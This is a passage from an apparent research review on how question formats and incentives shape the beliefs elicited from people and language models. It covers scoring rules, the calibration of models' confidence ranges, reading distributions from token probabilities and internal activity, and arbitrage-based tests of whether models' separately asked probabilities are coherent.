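| Choices that were best responses | 76% | 83% |

The difference in best responses could easily be due to chance. The frequency question gives a range instead of an exact probability. For example, 10 out of 20 is the best answer for any belief between 10/21 and 11/21, or about 48% to 52%. But this loses little precision, because 88% of the answers under the Karni method were multiples of five percentage points.

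Confusion probably explains many of the 50% answers. With the Karni method, 45% of the people who got every question wrong on a short reasoning test answered 50%, compared with 22% of everyone else. These answers could have raised the best-response rate, because the safe option had the higher expected payoff unless the partner was more than two-thirds likely to take the risk. A confused person who answered 50% and played safe would therefore have looked consistent.

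Payment didn't ensure coherent percentiles either. Schlag and Tremewan asked participants to estimate the median and quartiles of other people's contributions in another game. For the median, they paid participants whose number fell between two randomly drawn contributions. Even so, 24% of participants gave a lower quartile above their own median and 8% gave an upper quartile below it, so these answers failed even the order check.

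### What happens when people see the incentives

Economists often use scoring rules to pay people for the beliefs they report. The quadratic rule, which deducts money in proportion to the squared error, encourages risk-averse people to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. The binarized scoring rule avoids this in theory by paying with a chance of winning a fixed prize. If someone reports a probability q, they win with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If they believe the probability is p, their overall chance of winning is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p.

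Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this works in practice. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told participants the chance that it was red, so the right answer was known. They then asked for that chance and offered a prize of $8. If the chance of red was 80%, the options included these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
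|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All participants heard that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw how each report would change their chances gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who saw no figures. Only 15% of those who saw the figures were accurate in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Wrong answers also tended to move towards 50% when participants could see the figures. Another group saw no figures in advance but learned their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

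Seeing the details of the payment may have tempted participants to compromise. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises the chance from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Some participants said they answered 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced wrong answers only to 32.5%, a drop that could be random variation. When Danz and colleagues had other people choose between pairs of winning chances, without asking for a belief, most still failed to choose the best pair.

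The same thing happened with beliefs that people had formed themselves. Danz and colleagues asked students how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Among students with similar scores, men's answers were 15 percentage points higher than women's when the students saw no payment details. With the details, the gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who used only the version with payment details would have missed the difference in confidence.

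### Why bets and beliefs come apart

Risk aversion can make a choice look inconsistent when it isn't. In Schlag and Tremewan's game, someone whose utility is the square root of the payment should take the risk only if they think there is at least an 82% chance that their partner will too. If they state 75% and play safe, they have acted on their belief, but a researcher who assumes risk neutrality will count the choice as a mistake. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports in the urn experiments, because participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict those reports. A model has no money to lose, but it may imitate a cautious person if the prompt describes a gamble. An over/under bet with the same prize on both sides avoids this problem.

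People can also hedge between tasks. Suppose two players win a prize if they both choose A or both choose B, and each wins the same prize for predicting the other's move. A player can guarantee exactly one prize by choosing A and predicting B. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Blanco and colleagues in which 32.5% of people hedged when both tasks counted, compared with about 15% when only one did. In a less transparent game, Blanco and colleagues found no sign of hedging.

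Paying for only one task at random removes this kind of hedging, but the payment for the belief can still distort the choice. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes someone who deliberately picks a wrong answer on a test so that they can be certain it is wrong. For example, suppose a right answer pays €5, and the binarized rule offers a chance at a €10 prize for reporting how likely the answer is to be right. Someone whose best answer is 40% likely to be right, and who reports 40%, has a 76% chance of the prize and expects 0.4 × €5 + 0.76 × €10 = €9.60. If they instead choose an answer they know is wrong and report 0%, they get €10. Paying for one task at random halves both expected amounts, so the wrong answer still pays more.

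Neither problem should arise if an experimenter asks a model for its choice and its belief in separate conversations. The model has no payment to protect, and it can't see one conversation from the other. A single prompt that describes both rewards could bring the problem back, because a capable model might work out the best combined strategy.

Misunderstanding has a closer counterpart in models. A long description of lotteries may lead a model to copy a familiar example or answer 50%, which the experimenter could mistake for a belief. The urn experiment suggests a control. Before using a betting method to measure an unknown belief, the experimenter can tell the model that the chance of drawing red is 80% and check whether its bets fit that figure.

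Stating a belief can also change what people do, but the evidence is mixed. Schotter and Trevino review three experiments in which people decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Asking people what others would contribute lowered contributions in one experiment, raised them in another and made no difference in the third. In a repeated game with very unequal payoffs, Rutström and Wilcox found that paid belief questions changed how one of the two players behaved, but simply asking for a prediction did not. Players who weren't asked about their beliefs took about twenty rounds to reach the accuracy that paid questions produced at the start. The paid questions may have made people think harder and so changed the beliefs they were meant to measure.

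A new conversation removes this effect for a model. But a model that reasons in writing may estimate a probability before it bets, even if nobody asks for one. That estimate could then influence its choice, much as answering a belief question can influence a person's.

### When does a bet improve on a plain question?

Studies of people give mixed results on whether betting questions elicit truer beliefs than plain ones. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid methods did better than unpaid questions, and Schotter and Trevino report that payment made predictions more accurate in one of the contribution experiments. But Offerman and Sonnemans found that people paid by a scoring rule were no more accurate than those paid a flat fee. Armantier and Treich found that answers for imaginary rewards were less biased but more scattered than answers for real money. *Do We Need Complex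 Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who found that complex payment methods did not always produce better data than simply asking.

These studies mostly compare answers with facts or known probabilities, so they can't distinguish harder thinking from more honest reporting. A survey by Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues comes closer to testing the belief itself. It asked people what they expected inflation to be, then had them choose between an investment that depended on inflation and one with a fixed return. Stated expectations and investment choices were highly correlated. People who changed their expectations between surveys also tended to change their investments in the direction the new expectations implied. Surveys of this kind typically don't use a scoring rule, so a plain question can capture a belief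 that guides later choices.

Bets are most likely to help when people need a reason to think carefully, can easily see which option is better, and have no other stake in the outcome. Danz and colleagues suggest giving up some precision for simpler and stronger incentives, for example by asking only whether a probability is above 30%. An over/under question is similarly simple, but its incentive is weak near the median. When a bet needs a complicated payment scheme, it is safer to ask people a plain question and, if there is a prize, to assure them truthfully that accuracy pays.

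## How does the form of the question change a model's numerical estimates and intervals?

Language models, like people, usually give ranges that are too narrow, and the width of those ranges also depends on how the experimenter asks. For both, a format that makes the ranges contain the true answer more often doesn't necessarily bring them closer to what the model or person believes.

### How often do models' ranges contain the truth?

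Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities that became known only after the models' training data ended. One was the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, then Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. If the models' errors follow a bell curve, the best model's ranges were about three quarters as wide as they needed to be to reach 90%, and the worst model's about half as wide.

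Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the widths carried some information about uncertainty. Most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time when it lay between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko do not report a test expressing the same quantities in different units, so it is unclear whether large quantities are harder to predict or whether models write poor ranges for numbers with many digits.

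Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found far lower coverage in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%. Some misses came from poor estimates as well as narrow ranges. For percentages from an American health survey, the median prediction was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

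Conformal prediction can correct low coverage. It takes questions with known answers, measures how far the truth lies from the model's estimates or ranges, and widens later ranges enough to contain the truth as often as required. Hobor and colleagues used it to bring coverage close to 95% in most cases. They describe this as expanding the ranges two to five times, but their formula extends the new range by 2 to 5 times the old range's full width on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 25 with a range of 20 to 30 becomes a range of 5 to 45. The new range is a safer basis for decisions, but the extra width comes from past errors, not from the model's belief.

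### Does the requested percentage matter?

A 95% range should be wider than an 80% range for the same quantity. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, and found no correlation between the level and the width of the range. This is weak evidence by itself, because the true answers ran from minus two billion to nearly ten trillion. In a correlation across all the questions, a few enormous ranges could hide an effect of confidence level on the rest.

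Coverage doesn't have this problem, and *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that it hardly changed either. The paper's test, FermiEval, uses estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (here 10^13), and the model gives a range of powers. The main models tested were small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and coverage stayed roughly the same whether the prompt asked for 90% or 99.8% ranges.

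More recent models respond to the percentage, though not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels, but the share of ranges containing the truth fell further below the requested level. This shortfall would shrink if every range were too narrow by the same factor and the errors followed a bell curve. At three quarters of the right width, for example, the 80%, 90% and 95% ranges would contain the truth 66%, 78% and 86% of the time, so the shortfall would drop from 14 percentage points to 9. There are two likely reasons for a growing shortfall. The models may add too little width when the level rises, which could be a fault in how they turn a belief into a range. Or they may make extreme errors more often than a bell curve predicts, in which case their beliefs probably give too little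 probability to extreme values.

Leaving out the percentage made the ranges narrower still. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68% of the time when the prompt named no level and 75% when it specified 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6's did so 67% and 74% of the time. The ranges without a percentage weren't necessarily overconfident, because a "plausible range" may mean one that contains the truth two times out of three. But under that reading, GPT-5.4's ranges should have been about 64% wider when the prompt specified 90%. The rise in coverage corresponds to ranges only about 16% wider, assuming bell-curve errors and unchanged estimates. Block and Harper found an even weaker response in people, whose 50% and 90% ranges had almost the same coverage.

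Qin and Andriushchenko also scored the ranges with an interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside. They measured both on a logarithmic scale so that large quantities wouldn't dominate. A range of 100 to 140 million ounces for the silver deficit would score 0.34, while a range of 140 to 200 would score 3.84, nearly all of it because the range misses the truth. The score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends, so forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of their belief. Naming the level lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 11.44 to 7.32, so the wider ranges were better forecasts. But a lower score doesn't show that a model has become more honest, because better knowledge also lowers it.

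Reasoning for longer had mixed effects. In QuantSightBench, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's was 77% at low effort, 78% at medium and 76% at high. In Hobor and colleagues' test, models gave wider ranges at higher effort, but their coverage did not change significantly.

### Building a range from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also built ranges for GPT-4o mini without asking it to write them. They told the model to answer with only the power of ten, as a whole number, and read the probabilities its output layer gave to the 20 most likely first tokens. They then took numbers in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the requested level. If the model gave 40% to 12, 35% to 13 and 16% to 14, the 90% range would run from 10^12 to 10^14.

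The table compares the two kinds of range. Its third column gives the coverage that Epstein and colleagues' theory of overconfidence implies for written ranges when the theory's one free parameter is set to 65%.

| Requested level | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage implied by the theory | Coverage of token-probability ranges | Interval score, written | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
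| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Using token probabilities raised coverage at every level but worsened the interval score at 90%. Since the model missed less often, either the ranges had become too wide to justify the gain in coverage or the remaining misses were larger. One possible cause is that the range includes everything between its lowest and highest number. If the third candidate in the example were 3 instead of 14, the range would run from 10^3 to 10^13, although the model gave almost no probability to most of the values in between.

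GPT-4o mini could reason briefly before writing a range, but in the other format it had to produce a number at once. Its token probabilities may therefore describe its uncertainty before it had worked anything out, so the higher coverage does not necessarily show that the model held a wider belief than its written ranges expressed. An experimenter could test this by having the model reason first in both formats.

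### Does a model use only part of its distribution?

Epstein and colleagues explain the narrow written ranges with a theory they call the perception tunnel. They assume that the model has inferred a full distribution F for the answer, but that in each reply it treats a randomly placed slice of F, holding a share β of the probability, as the whole distribution. If this is right, the written ranges are unfaithful because they leave out possibilities that the model's own belief includes.

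Suppose β is 65% and one reply uses the slice from the 10th to the 75th percentile of F. To give a 90% range, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, and each of these pieces is 3.25% of the full distribution. The range then runs from about the 13th percentile to the 72nd and holds 58.5% of the probability. For a requested level c, the range holds β × c of the probability in F wherever the slice is, so if F is calibrated, coverage is also β × c.

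This formula explains why coverage levels off well below 100%, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o mini's results especially well. The predicted coverage rises with the requested level, from 59% to 64%, while the observed coverage falls and then rises. With 500 test questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the formula isn't clearly wrong. But the three figures fit slightly better with the simpler idea that the model ignores the requested level and always gives a range with about 62% coverage.

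Repeating the question would be a stricter test of the theory. If the slice moves between replies, the ends of the range must move too. With β at 65%, the lower end of a 90% range would vary between about the 3rd and the 38th percentile of F. Epstein and colleagues proved that 5% of these lower ends fall below the true 5th percentile of F, whatever β is. An experimenter could therefore ask for the range many times, take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends, and recover the model's full 90% range. Unlike conformal prediction, this method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it would recover the model's belief even if that belief were wrong.

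Epstein and colleagues didn't try this method on a model. It can't widen the ranges of a model that gives the same range every time, as GPT-OSS-120B did on 95% of the probability questions in Andrews and Sarkar's test. Under the theory, identical ranges mean that β is 100% and the model is already reporting its full belief, so if those ranges still had low coverage, the belief itself would have to be wrong.

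### Reading a distribution from internal activity

A full distribution may also be readable from the model's internal activity before it writes anything. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* sampled 100 numbers from Llama-2-7B, an old base model, as continuations of a series. In addition to the probes for the mean and median, it trained probes to predict seven percentiles of those samples, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, using only the model's internal activity before the first digit. On artificial series, the probes' 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own samples, and the predicted spread closely followed the actual spread.

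These figures measure how often the probe's intervals contain the model's replies, not the true values, so a probe could score perfectly even if the model's forecasts were useless. They show that the model's internal activity encodes how much its replies will vary. Whether this variation reflects uncertainty depends on the task. When a base model continues a noisy series, the spread of its samples should match its uncertainty about the next number. But a chat model can give the same best guess every time while being very uncertain, as in the lifespan example.

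The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Their 90% ranges contained 82% of the samples on real-world data sets they hadn't been trained on, and 68% when they had been trained only on artificial series. A narrow range from a probe may therefore reflect the probe's error rather than the model's. The study also didn't include ranges written by the model itself. Comparing written ranges with those from well-tested probes on the same questions would test the perception-tunnel theory that models leave out part of the distribution when they write.

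### Percentiles, parameters and wording

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, compared several written formats and found that the choice had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. They asked about 178 statistics, many of them for narrow groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. o4-mini and GPT-4o chose a type of curve to describe their belief, then gave its parameters, five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, or a mean and standard deviation, depending on the format.

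The three formats were similar. In each, the model reasoned about the quantity and picked a bell curve, a lognormal curve or, for proportions, a beta curve. For a lognormal curve, the parameter prompt included an instruction to decide on the median first and take its logarithm. A model could therefore have settled on the same curve each time and reported different numbers from it. The change from ranges to bins in Haran and colleagues' experiments was quite different, because the bins required people to give a probability to every part of the scale. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of formats that lead a model to think differently.

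The prompt for a mean and standard deviation was also ambiguous, because it described the mean as the "most likely value", which is the mode. This matters when beliefs are skewed. In the earlier planning example, the mean was 60 days and the mode 35, so a model that followed the description would have reported a much lower number than one that followed the word "mean".

The wording of a request for a range may matter more than whether it asks for percentiles or parameters. Renda and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty about the true average, not the variation between individuals. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" on questions such as what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. In statistics, that phrase often refers to a survey's margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If 20% of 1,000 respondents have the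 trait, the interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. A model could give this interval for a hypothetical survey even if its own uncertainty about the real share extends from 10% to 40%.

The two studies' results are compatible with this explanation. Both drew questions from the same American health survey and from job listings on Glassdoor. On these questions, the best models in OpenEstimate had more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations of their mean, a range that holds about 95% of a bell curve. No model in Hobor and colleagues' study got above 44% across its four data sets, although most of those models were newer. The two studies asked different questions, so confirming the explanation would require testing both wordings on identical ones. If the wording is responsible, some of the narrow ranges were reasonable answers to a different question, and their low coverage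 is weak evidence about the models' beliefs.

### Separate questions or one list

Asking a model for several numbers at once can make them more consistent with each other but a worse fit to the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places. The models gave each height in a separate conversation in the pointwise format, and listed all the heights in one reply in the joint format. The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, answered without written reasoning.

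In one experiment, the prompt gave two points and named the type of curve, which left many curves possible. Lei and Cooper calculated how far apart these curves were at each location and checked whether the models' answers varied most where the curves were furthest apart. With a neutral prompt, the correlation was often weak or negative. Warning the models that many curves would fit strengthened the correlation in the pointwise format but had much less effect in the joint format.

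Heights listed together in one reply formed more consistent curves but were less often compatible with the two given points. Lei and Cooper attribute this to each height depending on the ones before it, so that an early error affects the rest. Consistency within a single reply is therefore poor evidence of a stable belief, since the model may only be continuing a curve it has started.

Lei and Cooper use "belief" for whatever predictions a format produces, so their results don't show which format is closer to a latent belief separate from both. But the format did affect the performance of a search program that used the models' predictions and token probabilities to decide which settings to try next. With GPT-4o, the pointwise format led to better results than the joint format on a standard mathematical function. With Qwen3.5-397B, it led to faster early progress in tuning a machine-learning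 program. Because the search program chose the settings, these results don't show what the models themselves would have chosen.

Asking about each quantity in a separate conversation doesn't show how a model thinks the quantities are related. Suppose a model forecasts sales for each of three months with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of the total is about 17 if the months are unrelated and 30 if they rise and fall together. The monthly forecasts are the same in both cases, so an experimenter would also need to ask about the total.

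Several estimates of the same quantity are also less useful when they come from one reply. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that averaging two guesses from one person improves accuracy, but that those guesses come at different times and are fairly independent. Estimates that a model writes in a single reply depend on one another. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested this approach on probabilities with five model families and found no uniform benefit. Asking for many percentiles can also cause formatting errors. Because these errors persisted across retries, *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasting, asked language models only for medians.

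### One range or two bounds

Qin and Andriushchenko, Hobor and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues all asked for both ends of a range in the same reply. Soll and Klayman found that people's 80% intervals contained the truth much more often when they gave the lower and upper bounds in answer to separate prompts. No one appears to have published a test of whether this also works with language models.

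The closest evidence is a small experiment in a forum post, *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*. It asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the size of various bird genera, families and orders, with a new session for each group. A family contains all of its genera, so each percentile for a genus should be no higher than the same percentile for its family. Some models contradicted themselves, regardless of how accurate their answers were. The author considers the test somewhat underpowered. It also asked for all three percentiles of a group in the same session, so it doesn't show whether asking for the bounds separately would give different answers from asking for a single range.

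There also seem to be no large studies of coverage for models released since mid-2026. QuantSightBench found improvement from one generation to the next, so its figures may well understate what the newest models can do.

To test one-sided bounds directly, researchers could ask a model the same 500 questions in three ways: for an 80% range, for two 90% bounds in one conversation, and for the same two bounds in separate conversations. If Soll and Klayman are right that each bound prompts a new search of memory, separate conversations should give the widest ranges, at least when the model reasons before answering. Comparing the two versions with bounds would show whether separating the conversations matters or only the wording does. With 500 questions, a gain as large as the one found in people would be easy to detect.

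To find out whether the separate bounds were closer to the model's belief than the single range, the experimenter would also need to ask for probabilities in new conversations. Suppose a model gives 25 to 70 weeks as its 80% range for a bridge repair, but gives 18 and 85 weeks when asked for each bound separately. If it then gives a 10% chance that the repair takes under 18 weeks and a 20% chance that it takes under 25, the separate lower bound matches its probabilities and the single range was too narrow. If it gives 4% and 10% instead, the lower end of the single range was closer to its belief, and the separate bound would have raised coverage by widening the range beyond what the model believed.

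## Are a model's probabilities coherent when each is asked for separately?

A model's probabilities are seldom exactly coherent when each is asked for separately, and some of the contradictions are large. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance in one chat that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance in another that it would not. The paper also found that the model gave Russia a 60% chance of holding at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of holding at least 75%.

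Event probabilities are easier to check than ranges, because logic determines exactly how the answers should relate to each other. Researchers first tested language models on one rule at a time, and later on whole sets of related events.

### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used a method from research on people. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2 for the probabilities of events in 24 pairs, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

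The models' sums, which should equal zero, deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. People's sums are close to zero on average when they have equal numbers of plus and minus terms. With one extra plus term they are too high, and with two they are off by about twice as much. The larger models' sums were closer to zero.

This pattern doesn't require an incoherent belief. In the explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour, someone judging an event with an underlying probability θ imagines N cases and mixes the result with a prior centred on 50%, whose strength is β. The average answer is then:

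- (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

When N is 8 and β is 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 20% for rain, 30% for cold without rain, and 50% for rain or cold. The average answers are then 26%, 34% and 50%, so the first two add up to 60% instead of 50%. Checking an event and its opposite would not reveal the problem, because 20% and 80% become 26% and 74%, which still add up to 100%.

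If this explanation were right, an experimenter could correct for the pull towards 50% and recover a coherent belief. But Zhu and Griffiths' data fit equally well with a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the imagined cases. A model that answered 50% to everything would also produce a similar pattern, without having any belief about the weather.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found errors that fit this pattern in a typed-decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed types of question such as yes-or-no and multiple choice. When the model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of three exclusive outcomes, the probabilities added up to 114% on average. Its errors on events and their opposites were smaller, at about 6 points, which was also the difference between two wordings of the opposite.

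Later in 2024, Paleka and colleagues applied their ten rules to forecasts by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. On questions from prediction websites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks comparing an event with its opposite and 56% of those comparing two wordings of the same event.

Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were more accurate, but this depended on which probability rule was checked. Contradictions between conditional and joint probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For contradictions between the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Passing this check, the simplest one, is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate.

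### Fourteen questions about one stock

Checking rules one at a time can miss a contradiction that involves many answers. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a test that covers everything the laws of probability imply for a fixed set of events. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates in late 2025, giving 100 "stock-days". Each prompt left out the stock's name and showed its previous 60 daily returns in units of their standard deviation.

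The model then had to forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. They asked about every combination of bins except none and all four, 14 events in total, each in a new session. In one example, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 percentage points less than the third. An opponent betting on all three events could guarantee a profit of a third of that gap, or 0.011 per unit staked.

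They used this arbitrage profit, the largest sure gain per unit staked, to compare 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average of 0.002. Even that is about 40 times what rounding could produce, and on 6 of the 100 stock-days the profit was at least 0.01. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, which is not much more coherent than a model that answered 50% to all 14 questions. That model would score 0.25, because its four single bins would add up to 200% and each would have to fall by 25 points.

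The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their arbitrage profits varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. Ranking the models by either measure gave mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of that agreement follows from arithmetic. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows that moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set lowers its total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. With an arbitrage profit of 0.2, at least one of the 14 answers has to move by 0.2, so the average squared error must fall by at least 0.04/14, or about 0.003. The gap between the best and worst Brier scores was 0.019. Incoherence alone therefore explains some of Mistral's inaccuracy,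 but the other models' contradictions may mostly reflect weaker forecasting in general. Some of the models may also have been trained on data that included the actual returns, and memorizing them would have improved both scores.

Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more contradictions. To rule out the effect of asking more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared linked and unlinked sets of eight events each. In a linked set, the chances of several joint outcomes had to add up to the chance of another event in the set. Arbitrage profits were higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, partly because a linked set has one more equation for the answers to violate.

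### The same events in a different prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then kept the 14 events and changed the prompt. They ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may react differently.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| List how often past returns fell in each bin | Fell |
| Tell the model to count past returns in each bin, then use judgment | Rose a lot |
| Name the company | Rose slightly |
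| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose a lot |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Fell |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rose |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell nearly to zero |
| Average up to five replies before checking | Fell modestly |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Usually rose, up to about tenfold |

Because the model nearly always gave the same answer again, a change of prompt mattered more than another attempt.

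The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The largest effects came from a remark that the user felt optimistic and a remark that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. The second could make the answers incoherent because it came with every question, including those about opposite events. If a model would otherwise answer 40% and 60%, and each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 70%, it will answer 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. Optimism about a stock could be real evidence, but a coherent forecaster would then raise the chance of a gain and lower the chance of a loss by the same amount.

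*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a reason to expect answers to depend on irrelevant features of a prompt. Suppose half of the training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it. Of the text in one style, 60% comes from those who assert it, and in another style, only 40% does. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance in the first style and 40% in the second. Both are correct predictions of what the writers would say, but a user's style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction, though post-training might, since it changes the model's objective.

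The first two rows of the table suggest that GPT-OSS-120B was coherent because listing the frequencies of past returns gave every session the same starting point. If 9 of the 60 past returns were below −1 and 21 were between −1 and 0, a model that only reported these frequencies would answer 15% and 35%, and 50% for the two bins together, so it would be perfectly coherent across any number of separate sessions. Telling the model to count the frequencies and then use its judgment may have made it less coherent, because it could miscount or adjust differently in each session. Low arbitrage profit can therefore come from repeating one calculation, without any forecast that persists from one conversation to the next.

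### What two conversations have in common

Two separate conversations with a model share only the model and any text the experimenter puts in both prompts. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this shared text matters a great deal.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B on questions about politics, business and other current affairs, without supplying any evidence. The questions came in 30 groups: ten events with their opposites, ten series of six thresholds, and ten pairs of equivalent wordings. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and consistency rule. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one group out of 30 for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen, the oldest of the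 three.

The rates for separate chats probably exaggerate the problem, because the study counted any difference as a violation and each answer was a single random sample. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, courts either "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% may be sensible. Even Gemini's total of 123% for Taiwan could be due to chance in sampling, if its answers vary as much as those Yamin and colleagues measured in other models.

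Potash put all the evidence in the prompt and found much smaller contradictions. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. One source, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. In separate calls, the model has to estimate the chance that the plant will close, the chance that the newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct answers are 30.7% for closure, 25.8% for a careful newspaper, 11.4% for closure if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the first answer must equal the weighted average of the last two:

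- 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%

A model is coherent if its four answers fit this equation, even if all four are wrong. The table shows the gap between seven models' direct answers and the averages calculated from their other answers. Gaps are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The lasting gap is what remains after correcting for the effect of wording. It can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large errors.

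| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Is the lasting gap clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

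The two best models' direct answers differed from their rebuilt ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Models that reasoned longer weren't more coherent, though this is weak evidence because the models ran at different effort settings. Potash also found no link between longer reasoning and greater coherence when comparing different wordings of one question to the same model.

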